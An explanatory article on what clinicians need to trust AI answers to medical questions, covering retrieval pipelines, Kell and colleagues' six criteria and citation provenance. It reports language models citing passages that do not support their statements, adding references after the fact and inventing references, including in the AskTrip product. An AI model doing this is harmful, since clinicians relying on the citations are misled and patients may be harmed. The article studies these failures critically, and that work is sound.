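# What clinicians need in order to trust AI answers to medical questions: provenance, faithfulness and transparency of evidence

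## Clinical questions, evidence-based medicine and how answering systems work

A clinical question-answering system is software that uses published medical evidence to answer questions clinicians ask in ordinary language. For example, a doctor types "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" and soon gets a few paragraphs with numbered references. Other software answers questions about one patient's record, which is a different task with different problems.

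Researchers had been building systems to answer medical questions since at least the 2000s, yet few clinicians used them. Kell, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*, named lack of trust as one likely reason. An answer of "trimethoprim 200mg" may well be right, but a doctor can't tell from it alone whether it came from a national guideline or from one expert's opinion in a journal editorial. Kell and colleagues proposed six criteria that an answer should meet before a clinician acts on it. Clinicians have since adopted a new generation of these systems in very large numbers, mostly before anyone had established whether the answers meet such criteria.

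### What clinicians ask and how long they have

More than half of the questions that clinicians have at work go unanswered. *Clinical questions raised by clinicians at the point of care* (2014), a review cited by Kell and colleagues, pooled 11 studies in which researchers interviewed clinicians after each patient visit. The clinicians raised 0.57 questions per patient. They pursued 51% of their questions and found answers to 78% of those, or about 40% of all the questions they raised. Lack of time and doubt that a useful answer existed were the main barriers. Kell and colleagues add that clinicians usually spend less than three minutes on a search.

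These numbers are old, since the review included nothing published after May 2011. Estimates also vary considerably between studies. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* gives a range of 0.07 to 1.85 questions per patient in primary care.

Most clinical questions do seem to have answers. *Clinical questions in primary care* found that pre-appraised evidence (summaries whose editors have already sifted and judged the research) could answer most of the questions that came up in two family practices, though two teaching practices are a small sample. Searching also appears to help when clinicians do it. In two earlier experiments, giving clinicians a system for searching the medical literature raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 50% and from 32% to 46%. Time is the harder obstacle. A doctor with three minutes cannot find and compare several reviews,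 and tends to try Google or ask a colleague. Kell and colleagues object to both habits, because general search engines do not rank results by rigour and a colleague may pass on something incomplete or wrong.

In the 2014 review, 34% of the questions concerned drug treatment and 24% concerned the possible causes of a symptom or test result. More recently, Trip Database, a search engine for clinical evidence, had received around 19,000 questions through its answering system, AskTrip, by May 2026. According to its report *What clinicians are really trying to find out* (2026), many of these are about whether evidence applies to particular patients, such as older adults, pregnant patients or people with failing kidneys, or about what to do when local and national guidance differ. The company warns that such logs reflect who uses the system and what its interface encourages. If the pattern is real,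 though, an answer that only reports a trial correctly will often fail to address the clinician's question.

### Why some studies count for more than others

Evidence-based medicine means basing care on the most rigorous research available, as judged by explicit rules. These rules start from the type of study, and an invented example of a new headache drug can illustrate the reasoning behind them.

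A case report describes what happened to one patient or a handful. If a patient takes a drug and their headaches stop, nobody can tell from that one case whether the headaches would have stopped anyway. Case reports can still give the first warning of a rare side effect. An observational study follows many people and compares those who took the drug with those who did not. Large numbers reduce the effect of chance, but the people who took the drug may have been younger, richer or less ill to begin with, and statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

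A randomised trial deals with that problem by letting chance decide who gets the drug. With enough patients, the groups will be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured, so a difference in headaches afterwards is probably caused by the drug. But trials can be small or short, and they often leave out elderly patients with several diseases, even though clinicians see many of them.

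The result of one trial can also be a fluke, and people can cite only the trials that support their case. A systematic review guards against this by finding, appraising and combining all the research on one question by a stated method. Maggio, Aakre and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources* to study whether reference tools such as UpToDate improve care. They searched four databases with a librarian's help, and two reviewers independently screened 10,811 candidate studies, of which 25 were included. Pooling the studies that compared a tool with no tool, they found that clinicians' behaviour improved by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically vary) and patients' outcomes by 0.19. However, only five of the 25 studies were randomised, ten reported potential conflicts of interest, and the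 average quality score was 2.3 out of 6. A reader told only that "reference tools improve patient outcomes" would not know these reasons for caution.

A clinical guideline recommends what to do. A professional or public body writes it by weighing benefits against harms, and often costs, using evidence that ideally comes from systematic reviews. Guidelines are usually the most useful documents for a busy clinician, which is partly why Kell and colleagues rank sound guidelines and systematic reviews above individual studies and expert opinion. This ranking is a rule of thumb, since a review of bad trials is still weak evidence and a guideline can be years out of date. More refined schemes such as GRADE, the most widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence, take into account much more than the type of study.

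### From question to cited answer

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text. When it answers a medical question unaided, it relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date, and the answer doesn't come from a specific document that the reader can open. Many medical systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and the model then writes its answer from them.

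Two papers examine how answering systems work internally. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, built a small system that draws on medical textbooks and tested 40 configurations on 1,273 exam questions. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check each stage of how two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 questions. Half of the questions came from real patients and half imitated the US medical licensing exam.

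Before anyone asks a question, developers choose the documents, cut them into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Where the cuts fall matters, because a careless cut can separate a dose from the condition it applies to. Sultana and colleagues kept every passage inside one textbook section and ended it at a full stop. In early tests, when they cut passages at a fixed length, the system did about as well as it did with no documents.

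Many systems then rewrite the user's question for searching. Sultana and colleagues had their model turn a long story about a seven-year-old with asthma, whose chest tightens in his mother's garden, into "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". They instructed the model to remove patient details that textbooks do not contain. This suits an exam, but in a clinic the rewrite may remove the detail that determines the treatment.

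For the search itself, the system converts the question into a vector *q* and compares it with each passage vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Some systems also run an ordinary keyword search and merge the two lists. In the textbook system, merging took more than three times as long as using vectors alone and was slightly less accurate. For 31% of the questions that Kim and colleagues used, none of the top 16 passages the search returned was relevant.

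The results are then ranked, because a quick search returns too many. Sultana and colleagues retrieved up to 150 candidates and used a second model to read the question together with each candidate and score the pair. They kept only the six highest-scoring candidates because they had noticed that much longer inputs could reduce accuracy. This kind of score measures how well a passage matches the question, so a weak study that repeats the question's wording can outrank a sound guideline.

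The language model then has to select which passages to use, and it often selects badly. GPT-4o cited on average 1.8 of the about 3.5 relevant passages available per question, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones.

When writing an answer, the model combines the passages it has selected with information from its training, and nothing in the design forces it to keep the two separate. It can overstate a passage's finding or leave out which patients the finding applies to.

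The citations come last, usually as numbers attached to sentences. The model can cite a passage that has no bearing on the sentence, or a publication that does not exist. About 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's came from outside the retrieved passages. Kim and colleagues looked for these outside references online and could not confirm 13% of those from GPT-4o and 77% of those from Llama.

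Overall, plain retrieval made both models slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62%. Its statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it attached a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it attached an irrelevant one. The model evidently drew most of these statements from its training and then added references. A doctor who checked only whether the statements were true would not have noticed that the references often contained nothing to support them.

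Better engineering improves the results of retrieval. When Kim and colleagues added a filter for irrelevant passages and a rewriting step, Llama scored up to 12 points higher than it did unaided on one set of exam questions, and GPT-4o scored 3.4 points higher. GPT-4o did not improve on the tests where it already scored highly. Sultana and colleagues raised their medical model's score from 55.5% to 60.5% with the full set of components, but the same model reached 59.7% with no documents when it reasoned step by step first. Exam scores are therefore a poor argument for retrieval, and a better one is that documents can be newer than the model and readers can open them.

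All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. But the same kinds of failure do occur in working systems. In July 2025, Trip Database's *Quality and AskTrip problematic answers* (2025) reported that AskTrip had invented citations for one user and had cited a study of non-human subjects without clearly labelling it. Working systems can also search again when the first answer is poor. Trip Database's *Introducing Beyond Trip* (2025) explains that a moderate answer with three or fewer references, for example, triggers a wider search of Google Scholar and the research index OpenAlex, which takes another 20 to 30 seconds.

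### Who uses these systems, and for what

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) of 1,692 American physicians, conducted early in 2026, nearly 40% reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points from 2024. Much of the visible growth comes from OpenEvidence, a web-based tool that answers clinicians' plain-language questions with references. Its chief executive prefers to call it a search engine (Martyniuk and McNeil, *OpenEvidence*, 2026).

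The first large study of how clinicians use it, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. The study covered 952,008 verified US clinicians, who sent about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. The number of questions per user rose from 18 a month to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). These figures imply roughly 28 million questions in June 2026.

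Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, drug information 14.1% and diagnosis 13.9%. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that physicians within ten years of graduating used the platform most, relative to their numbers in the profession. Questions outside the physician's own specialty ranged from 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share to 88% in emergency medicine, surely partly because emergency physicians treat problems that belong to every other department. A cardiologist asking about a skin disease is less likely than a dermatologist to notice a wrong answer, and has more need of sources that can be checked.

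The study measured use and did not assess whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. The researchers had a language model sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose and topic, so the percentages depend on the model's labels. Three of the authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal also has a tie to the company. Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine* describes an agreement under which the platform's answers draw on the full text of 13 JAMA Network journals. These ties give little reason to doubt a count of users, but they would matter a great deal in a study of accuracy. The Swiss physician Jean Gabriel Jeannot (2026) writes in *OpenEvidence* that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis and exam questions, and that the tools' reliability on the choice of a treatment or dose, which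 is what clinicians mainly ask about, remains largely unknown.

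## The six criteria and how earlier systems measured up

In their 2021 paper, Kell and colleagues identified three requirements for clinicians to trust an answer enough to act on it. Provenance means that the clinician can see where the evidence came from and how reliable that source is. Faithfulness means that the answer agrees with its source. Transparency means that the clinician can see how the system chose the answer and handled conflicting evidence.

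They then proposed six questions for assessing a system:

1. Do the answers come from reliable sources?
2. Does the system give guidance on what to do, or only information?
3. Is the answer useful where the clinician works, given the drugs, money and equipment available there?
4. Does the answer include enough rationale for the clinician to check it?
5. Does the system deal properly with conflicting evidence?
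6. Does the system handle uncertainty properly and tell the clinician about it?

Kell and colleagues want the systems themselves to follow the ranking of sources used in evidence-based medicine. They point out that many clinical questions ask for guidance, beginning "Should I ...?", and suggest that a system reply in the form "review X suggests the following action", which invites the clinician to consider whether the advice applies. The setting matters because, for example, one hospital's policy on bone scans may be useless in a region with few scanners. For the rationale, they cite earlier research in which users preferred a paragraph to a short phrase, and they recommend quoting the source instead of rewriting it.

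When sources conflict, the system should put the better evidence first. If equally good sources disagree, as some reviews of spinal manipulation for headaches do, it should show the disagreement. It should also withhold guidance when the evidence is weak or missing. For example, a search might find no relevant studies on whether speech therapy helps people with slurred speech after a brain injury, and the clinician then needs to know that the literature has no answer.

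These six questions fit the three requirements only loosely. The question about sources serves provenance, but it combines two matters, since a system can link every answer to a document and still rely on poor documents. The question about rationale serves faithfulness indirectly, because a clinician who sees the source text can check the answer against it, but none of the six covers whether the two agree. The questions about conflict and uncertainty serve transparency, though neither covers what the system searched or why it preferred one document to another when the documents didn't conflict. The questions about guidance and setting have more to do with usability than with any of the three requirements. Kell and colleagues also write that a reliable answer must be recent, but they include no question about dates.

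The criteria can also conflict, because a system that rightly withholds advice gives no guidance. Kell and colleagues' own mock-up of a good answer about headaches lists reviews that disagree but recommends nothing, so they had to treat the rationale criterion as inapplicable. Counting how many criteria an answer meets is therefore a crude way to judge it.

### Why "trimethoprim 200mg" is not enough

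The urinary infection example shows how an answer can be correct and still unusable. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes the UK's national guidelines. Its July 2019 summary, *UTI (lower)*, lists trimethoprim as one of two first choices for women who are not pregnant, at a dose of 200 mg twice a day for three days, provided that the risk of resistant bacteria is low.

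The bare answer leaves out how often to take the drug, for how long, and who should take it. A man needs seven days of treatment. The standard dose for a three-year-old is 50 mg, so 200 mg would be four times that amount. NICE does not list trimethoprim for pregnant women.

Kell and colleagues contrast the bare answer with NICE's recommendation for another antibiotic, nitrofurantoin. If the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) is at least 45 ml/minute, the doctor can prescribe 100 mg in a slow-release form twice a day for three days. If that form is unavailable, the dose is 50 mg four times a day. With this detail, the doctor knows what to check first, what to prescribe, when to stop and what to do if the slow-release form is unavailable.

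Even this recommendation is incomplete when quoted on its own. Kell and colleagues do not mention that NICE gives trimethoprim as a first choice in the same table, so a reader could easily conclude that NICE prefers nitrofurantoin. The three-day course is only for children and for women who are not pregnant. Men and pregnant women need seven days, and NICE advises against nitrofurantoin near the end of pregnancy and for men whose prostate may be infected. A system that copied the recommendation word for word would omit these limits, because they appear in the headings and notes around it.

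The best answer may even be to take no antibiotic yet. NICE suggests that doctors consider giving non-pregnant women a back-up prescription, to use if symptoms get worse or do not start to improve within 48 hours. Kell and colleagues acknowledge that "perhaps an antibiotic is not always needed". A system that answers only the narrow question would not mention this option.

Location matters too, because local guidelines differ and NICE tells prescribers to take account of local resistance. The Nottinghamshire guideline *lower uti* lists nitrofurantoin first, with trimethoprim as a second-line drug for people under 65 with no risk factors for resistance. In Scotland, Right Decisions' *Lower UTI without sepsis* lists trimethoprim among three first-line options. A doctor in Nottingham who got a correct, well-sourced answer from the Scottish guideline could therefore prescribe against local policy.

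### How nine earlier systems and datasets scored

Kell and colleagues applied their criteria to four answering systems and five datasets. A dataset here is a collection of questions with reference answers, which researchers use to train and test systems. The assessment was partly an exercise in imagination, because Kell and colleagues placed typical answers in a hypothetical web page and judged what a clinician would see. Their table gives these scores:

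| System or dataset | Reliable sources | Guidance | Setting | Rationale | Conflict | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| PubMedQA | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| MEDIQA-QA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MEDIQA-AnS | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| LiveQA-Medical | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MEANS | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
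| AskHERMES | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| CLINIQA | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| MedQA | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

None of the nine met the criteria on setting, conflict or uncertainty. Eight provided a rationale, mostly by showing text copied from the source. MEDIQA-QA and LiveQA-Medical scored highest, meeting three criteria each, but that evidently does not make them suitable for clinicians. They contain patients' questions and take their answers from MedlinePlus, an American health website for the public.

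BioASQ and PubMedQA have had the most influence on later research. According to *MedLogic-AQA* (2024), biomedical experts from across Europe write the BioASQ questions and supply relevant text snippets, short "exact" answers and longer "ideal" ones. Many of the questions, such as "Is the protein Papilin secreted?", would interest a laboratory scientist more than a family doctor. Kell and colleagues add that the BioASQ material contains no conflicting papers, so it can't train a system to handle conflicting evidence.

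PubMedQA pairs each question with the abstract of one study. A typical question is whether giving statins before heart bypass surgery reduces a certain heart rhythm disturbance afterwards. Because the system reads only one abstract, it cannot encounter disagreement between studies. The possible answers are yes, no and "maybe", although Kell and colleagues describe them as only yes or no. Answering "maybe" lets a system express doubt about a single study, but not about the evidence as a whole. Researchers still use both datasets. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) includes the yes/no questions from BioASQ and a harder version of PubMedQA in which the system has to find the evidence itself.

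Some of the scores are hard to defend. Kell and colleagues credited AskHERMES with reliable sources because it showed links, authors and dates, which are signs of provenance. They marked CLINIQA down for not ranking papers by reliability, although it also showed each paper's title and database number. Bauer and Berleant (2012) reported in *Usability survey of biomedical question answering systems* that AskHERMES even drew partly on Wikipedia.

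The paper is also inconsistent about MEDIQA-AnS, which summarises the MEDIQA-QA answers in simpler language. In the table, Kell and colleagues credit it with reliable sources and guidance but no rationale, while in the text they say it satisfies only the rationale criterion. The table is probably right, since the summaries are based on the same pages as MEDIQA-QA but do not quote them. MEDIQA-AnS does not meet the criteria on setting, conflict or uncertainty in either version.

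### The 2024 systematic review

Nine examples could have been a poor sample, but the same group later published a much larger assessment, *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). They searched four databases, followed up citations, and selected 79 studies from 7,506 records. Each study described and evaluated a complete system for health professionals.

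Kell and colleagues judged 85% of the systems to be at high risk of bias, using a checklist adapted from one for studies of clinical prediction models. High risk of bias here means that the evaluation may not show what it was intended to show. The main problem they found was the questions. Many were unrealistically simple, and most were hypothetical. Only five studies used questions that clinicians had asked during consultations. An appendix counts 46 papers with questions from an expert panel and 71 with answers from PubMed or MEDLINE, which hold guidelines, trials, laboratory studies and opinion pieces. All but two of the studies treated a major guideline and a letter to the editor as equally reliable.

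The reviewers rated each system as meeting each of the six criteria completely, partially or not at all. Only eight studies completely met any criterion. Five systems used reliable sources and two gave a full rationale, while most gave at least partial guidance. Very few considered the clinician's setting.

The drop in rationale scores, from eight of nine in 2021 to two of 79, comes largely from a stricter definition. In 2021 a passage copied from the source was enough, but the review gave only a partial rating to a passage that might contain the reasons. AskHERMES also lost its full mark for reliable sources, yet one of the five systems that kept full marks took its answers entirely from general sources, according to the review. The criteria evidently leave a lot to the rater's judgement, and two of the people who wrote them, Kell and Marshall, also did much of the rating.

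One system received full marks for dealing with conflict even though its method was basic. *Science Checker* (Rakotoson, Letaillieur and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that helps non-experts with questions such as whether a drug cures a disease. The tool finds relevant abstracts, picks out the important sentences, classifies each abstract as a yes, a no or neutral, and takes a simple majority vote. The user sees one of four verdicts: affirmative, negative, balanced if the studies are divided, or neutral if they cannot settle the question.

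Under this rule, three small, badly run studies outvote one large, careful trial, even though the best evidence should come first. The votes can also be wrong. Rakotoson and colleagues illustrate the method by asking whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. One abstract they count as a "no" compares how many infected and uninfected people had been taking the drug. That comparison is evidence about whether the drug prevents infection, but it is only weak evidence about whether it cures anyone.

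The review is inconsistent about whether any system communicated uncertainty. In the abstract, Kell and colleagues write that no system communicated confidence levels in its answers or sources. In the results, they credit *Science Checker* with communicating uncertainties, which is compatible with the abstract because a verdict of "balanced" reveals doubt without giving a confidence level. But later in the same section, they write that none of the systems presented any information about certainty, which contradicts what they said about *Science Checker*.

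In an older comparison, Bauer and Berleant tried EAGLi, a system the review also covers, and found that for some questions it listed possible answers with a confidence level beside each. That level probably reflected how well the answer matched the question rather than how strong the evidence was. It still seems safe to conclude that hardly any of these systems told clinicians how far to trust an answer.

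Only seven of the 79 studies included an evaluation by users. In the one dedicated usability study, 20 medical professionals looked at a system that grouped its answers by treatment and agreed that the grouping helped them find answers. Google came first in two of the three studies that compared ease of use.

The review contains some early support for the criteria. Two studies found that ranking articles by strength of evidence made answers more accurate, and another found that restricting the search to trustworthy websites made answers more relevant. Clinicians who compared two versions of AskHERMES found passages of several sentences more relevant than single sentences. These findings concern sources and rationale, but do not show that better answers led clinicians to trust a system more or treat patients better.

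### Untested proposals

Kell and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their criteria "need to be empirically tested", ideally in real clinical practice. They also called for new datasets with trustworthy sources, conflicting answers and questions that have no answer.

Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) have since built one such dataset, *RealMedQA*. They used NICE recommendations as the answers and had six medical students and a language model write the questions. Four of the students then checked 1,200 question-answer pairs and judged that only 230 (19%) combined a question a doctor would plausibly ask with a recommendation that completely answered it. Kell and colleagues consider that the dataset meets three of the six criteria, those on reliability, guidance and rationale. None of the nine systems and datasets in the 2021 assessment had met the other three.

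The students also disagreed about what counts as an answer. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For questions written by people, kappa was 0.64 on whether a doctor would ask the question but only 0.30 on whether the recommendation answered it. If trained raters agree so little on that, it will be even harder to score whether a system's rationale is "sufficient" or its handling of conflict "appropriate".

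A more basic objection is that the criteria come from researchers' judgement, not from a study of what clinicians need. Marshall is a family doctor, and the group drew on earlier research into clinicians' questions, but they did not ask clinicians to choose or rank the criteria. *Features of Effective Medical Knowledge Resources to Support Point of Care Learning* (Cook, Sorensen and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to such a study. It used 11 focus groups with 50 American physicians to identify nine features that influence which reference tools physicians choose.

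Efficiency came first, meaning a good chance of finding the answer quickly and without too much reading. The physicians also wanted tools that fitted into their routine, reflected local practice and were up to date. They mentioned credibility far less often than efficiency. Cook and colleagues suggest that physicians decide whether a tool is credible when they first adopt it and trust it implicitly from then on. The nine features do not include conflicting evidence or uncertainty.

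Other studies also support the criteria. *Identifying primary care clinicians’ preferences for, barriers to, and facilitators of information-seeking* interviewed 20 doctors and nurses in Singapore, who preferred evidence-based resources such as guidelines and UpToDate. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* surveyed acute-care clinicians, 79% of whom agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. However, that survey was about decision support in general, and what people say would increase their trust may differ from what actually does.

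How serious the objection is depends on what the criteria are for. Kell and colleagues hoped that meeting them would lead more clinicians to use these systems. The focus groups and the enormous growth in use since then cast doubt on that hope, since speed and convenience may matter more. But a tool's popularity does not make its answers safe to act on. If physicians stop questioning a tool once they have adopted it, they are unlikely to notice when its answers leave out a disagreement between studies. That makes the criterion on conflict more important, even though nobody in the focus groups asked for it.

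Both assessments predate the language-model products that clinicians use today. The review's search ended on 7 February 2023 and excluded systems not described in a peer-reviewed paper. Nine of the included studies used language models, but only for tasks such as finding and ranking passages. The low scores therefore cannot be applied to current products, which usually write several paragraphs with references and so avoid the problem of two-word answers. Their weakness is instead that they write their own sentences, which a clinician has to check against the cited source, whereas most of the older systems copied a source's wording accurately.

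## Provenance: tracing each statement to a document, version and passage

A clinician can check an answer against its source only if the answer identifies the source precisely. Provenance is the record of which document, version and passage a statement came from. With this record, a doctor who doubts a dose can quickly find the relevant paragraph in the correct edition of the guideline.

Provenance gives a doctor who can open the cited passage a chance to notice an unreliable source or an unfaithful answer, but it doesn't prevent either. An answer could link to the exact sentence of a case report and still rest on a single patient. A system could also cite NICE's summary on urinary infections and still recommend the three-day course of trimethoprim for a man, who needs the longer one.

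### What the record should contain

A usable record needs at least eight fields. Here they are for NICE's nitrofurantoin recommendation:

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing body | NICE | The doctor can't tell a national guideline from one hospital's policy |
| Title | *UTI (lower)* | The doctor may open the guideline on a related infection |
| Date | July 2019 | The doctor can't judge how much research has appeared since |
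| Version | The exact edition that the system read | The link may open newer text that no longer matches the answer |
| Passage | The table row giving 100 mg in slow-release form twice a day for three days | The doctor has to search the whole document |
| Population | Women who are not pregnant and whose kidneys filter well enough | A man may get too short a course |
| Region | United Kingdom | A doctor elsewhere may overlook local resistance |
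| Retraction status | Whether NICE has withdrawn or replaced the document, and when the system last checked | The system may repeat advice that NICE no longer gives |

Guidelines often give the population and region in a heading or note, so a system that splits documents into passages has to copy this information into the record of every passage it applies to.

### A benchmark with traceable evidence

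The most detailed example of such records comes from Med Evidence Bench, a test for AI models that Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Its 1,536 items, written in Chinese, range from recall of guidelines to the interpretation of real laboratory reports. Physicians divided the content of a good response into small criteria, 6,411 across all items, each of which a marker can judge as met or not met. The evidence comes from a closed collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks, which excludes unvetted material from the open web.

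Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to that claim, the claim links to an evidence record, and the record links to a span of text in a particular version of a document. The record holds the issuing organisation, title, year, version, text span, population and region, as well as laboratory details such as the specimen, unit and threshold. Zhao and colleagues store the type of source, the certainty of its evidence and the strength of its recommendation separately, since a prestigious guideline can base a recommendation on weak evidence. Their list of fields does not include retraction status, which matters little for guidelines and textbooks, but a system that cites individual trials would have to add it.

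A criterion needed more than a citation to enter the benchmark. Software compared each criterion with its evidence and classified it as verified, insufficiently supported or mismatched with the case, for instance because the guideline covered a different age group. Physicians then reviewed the findings and decided whether to include it. A company could not have physicians audit millions of answers this way, but it could build the records once for each document and reuse them.

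The ten AI systems tested seldom named their sources. On the laboratory reports, they earned on average 37% of the points for applying the right rule to the patient, but only 17% of the points for stating the rule and naming a source for it. The prompts did not ask for sources, and the expected sources were mostly Chinese guidelines, so the systems might have done better if asked. Developers evidently can't rely on a model to supply provenance unprompted.

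The version field makes it possible to work out what a guideline change affects. Suppose one criterion requires a model to compare an index of liver scarring with a guideline's threshold, and the issuing body then changes the threshold. The benchmark's maintainers can find every record that points to the old edition and compare the old passages with the new ones. Where the text is the same, they update the record. Physicians need to review only the criteria whose passages have changed. An answering system that kept the same records for its past answers could find the affected answers and warn the doctors who received them. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tried the process on successive editions. The product OpenEvidence has a feature that emails users about updates to questions they have asked before, according to *OpenEvidence*.

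Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, compared copies of BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians, from December 2025 and September 2026. Its editors had revised 283 of the US topics in those nine months, and 140 of the revisions substantively changed the clinical advice. A system that warned users whenever a document's date changed would have raised a false alarm about half the time, so a warning system needs to compare the passages themselves.

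### References that do not exist

The crudest failure of provenance is a reference to a publication that does not exist. Language models working without documents often produce such references with real researchers' names and a believable year. Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 69% of the references language models produced on biomedical topics were fabricated, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes that readers can hardly tell fabricated references from real ones without looking them up.

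Models invent fewer references when given a search engine, but they still invent some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open. Between 3% and 13% also had no archived copy and probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

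On a larger set of expert questions, medicine was among the fields where cited links failed most often. In medicine, 17.4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Rao and colleagues gave these three models a short program for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked automated visitors.

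At least one specialised medical tool now seems to avoid fabricated citations. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations. They confirmed none as fabricated, though they did not examine whether the references supported the answers. A review of 11 studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found no invented citations, but it did find errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. A doctor who uses such a tool is now more likely to find a real paper that does not support the sentence citing it than an invented paper. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that this lack of support was common even in leading general models with web search.

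Invented references have entered the medical literature itself. CIDRAP describes an audit in *The Lancet* in which researchers at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in open-access papers and found 4,046 that matched no publication. Such references are rare but increasing quickly. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. An AI system can therefore correctly cite a real review that describes a trial that never took place.

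### Citations that stop too early

An answer may cite a real guideline without identifying the relevant passage. A doctor with three minutes then has to find one recommendation among dozens, and will probably give up. Models also do worse with whole documents. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven of Google's Gemini models on questions answered by BMJ Best Practice articles. Every model followed the advice more closely when given a condensed extract of the relevant section than when given the full article, probably because a full article covers many kinds of patient and several lines of treatment, and models mix them up.

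*SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions using 57 American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) guidelines on breast and prostate cancer. Every passage it retrieves is labelled with its document and page number. After the model writes an answer, a checker opens each cited page and downgrades the answer if the page does not contain the claim, even when the claim is true. If a citation matches nothing in the collection, the user sees a warning instead of a link. Clicking on a valid citation opens the guideline with the source paragraph highlighted. The evaluation measured the accuracy of the answers, so it is still unclear whether highlighting leads clinicians to check more of them.

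Some citations lead to a document that only repeats somebody else's finding. For example, Kell and colleagues did not time any clinicians, so an answer that cited their 2021 paper for the three-minute limit on searches would send the reader to the wrong study.

This mistake is more serious with systematic reviews. A review's introduction may mention a small trial with a striking result, while the review's own analysis finds no benefit. If a system cites the review for the trial's result, readers will assume that the result comes from all the research combined. The review's reference to the trial may also be faulty, since about one in four references in medical journals contains some kind of error, according to CIDRAP. A provenance record can prevent the confusion if it names the original study and records whether the cited document produced the finding or only reported it.

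Systems may also read only a paper's abstract because they cannot access the rest. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, between 6.6% and 17.0% of the addresses blocked automated access, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. An abstract has little room to describe rare harms or the kinds of patient the researchers excluded. The abstract of a headache trial might report fewer headaches without mentioning that nobody over 65 took part. A reader who sees a link to the full paper will assume the system read all of it, so the record should show which parts it read. Licensing agreements such as the one between OpenEvidence and the JAMA Network journals help, but only for the journals they cover.

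### Guidelines from the wrong year or the wrong country

A real, precise citation can still lead to outdated advice. In 2019 ASCO revised its guideline on breast cancer biomarkers, measurements that help doctors choose a treatment. Kumar and colleagues point out that the revision changed the threshold for chemotherapy for many patients. A doctor who followed a precise citation to the 2016 edition would find the old threshold and might take the AI's answer as confirmed.

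Models remember a good deal of outdated advice from their training. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive editions of guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points that had changed. Without search tools, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Models' accuracy generally declined gradually as guidelines became newer, with no sudden drop at the date when their training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text. The effect of adding search tools ranged from a 3% loss in accuracy to a 14% gain.

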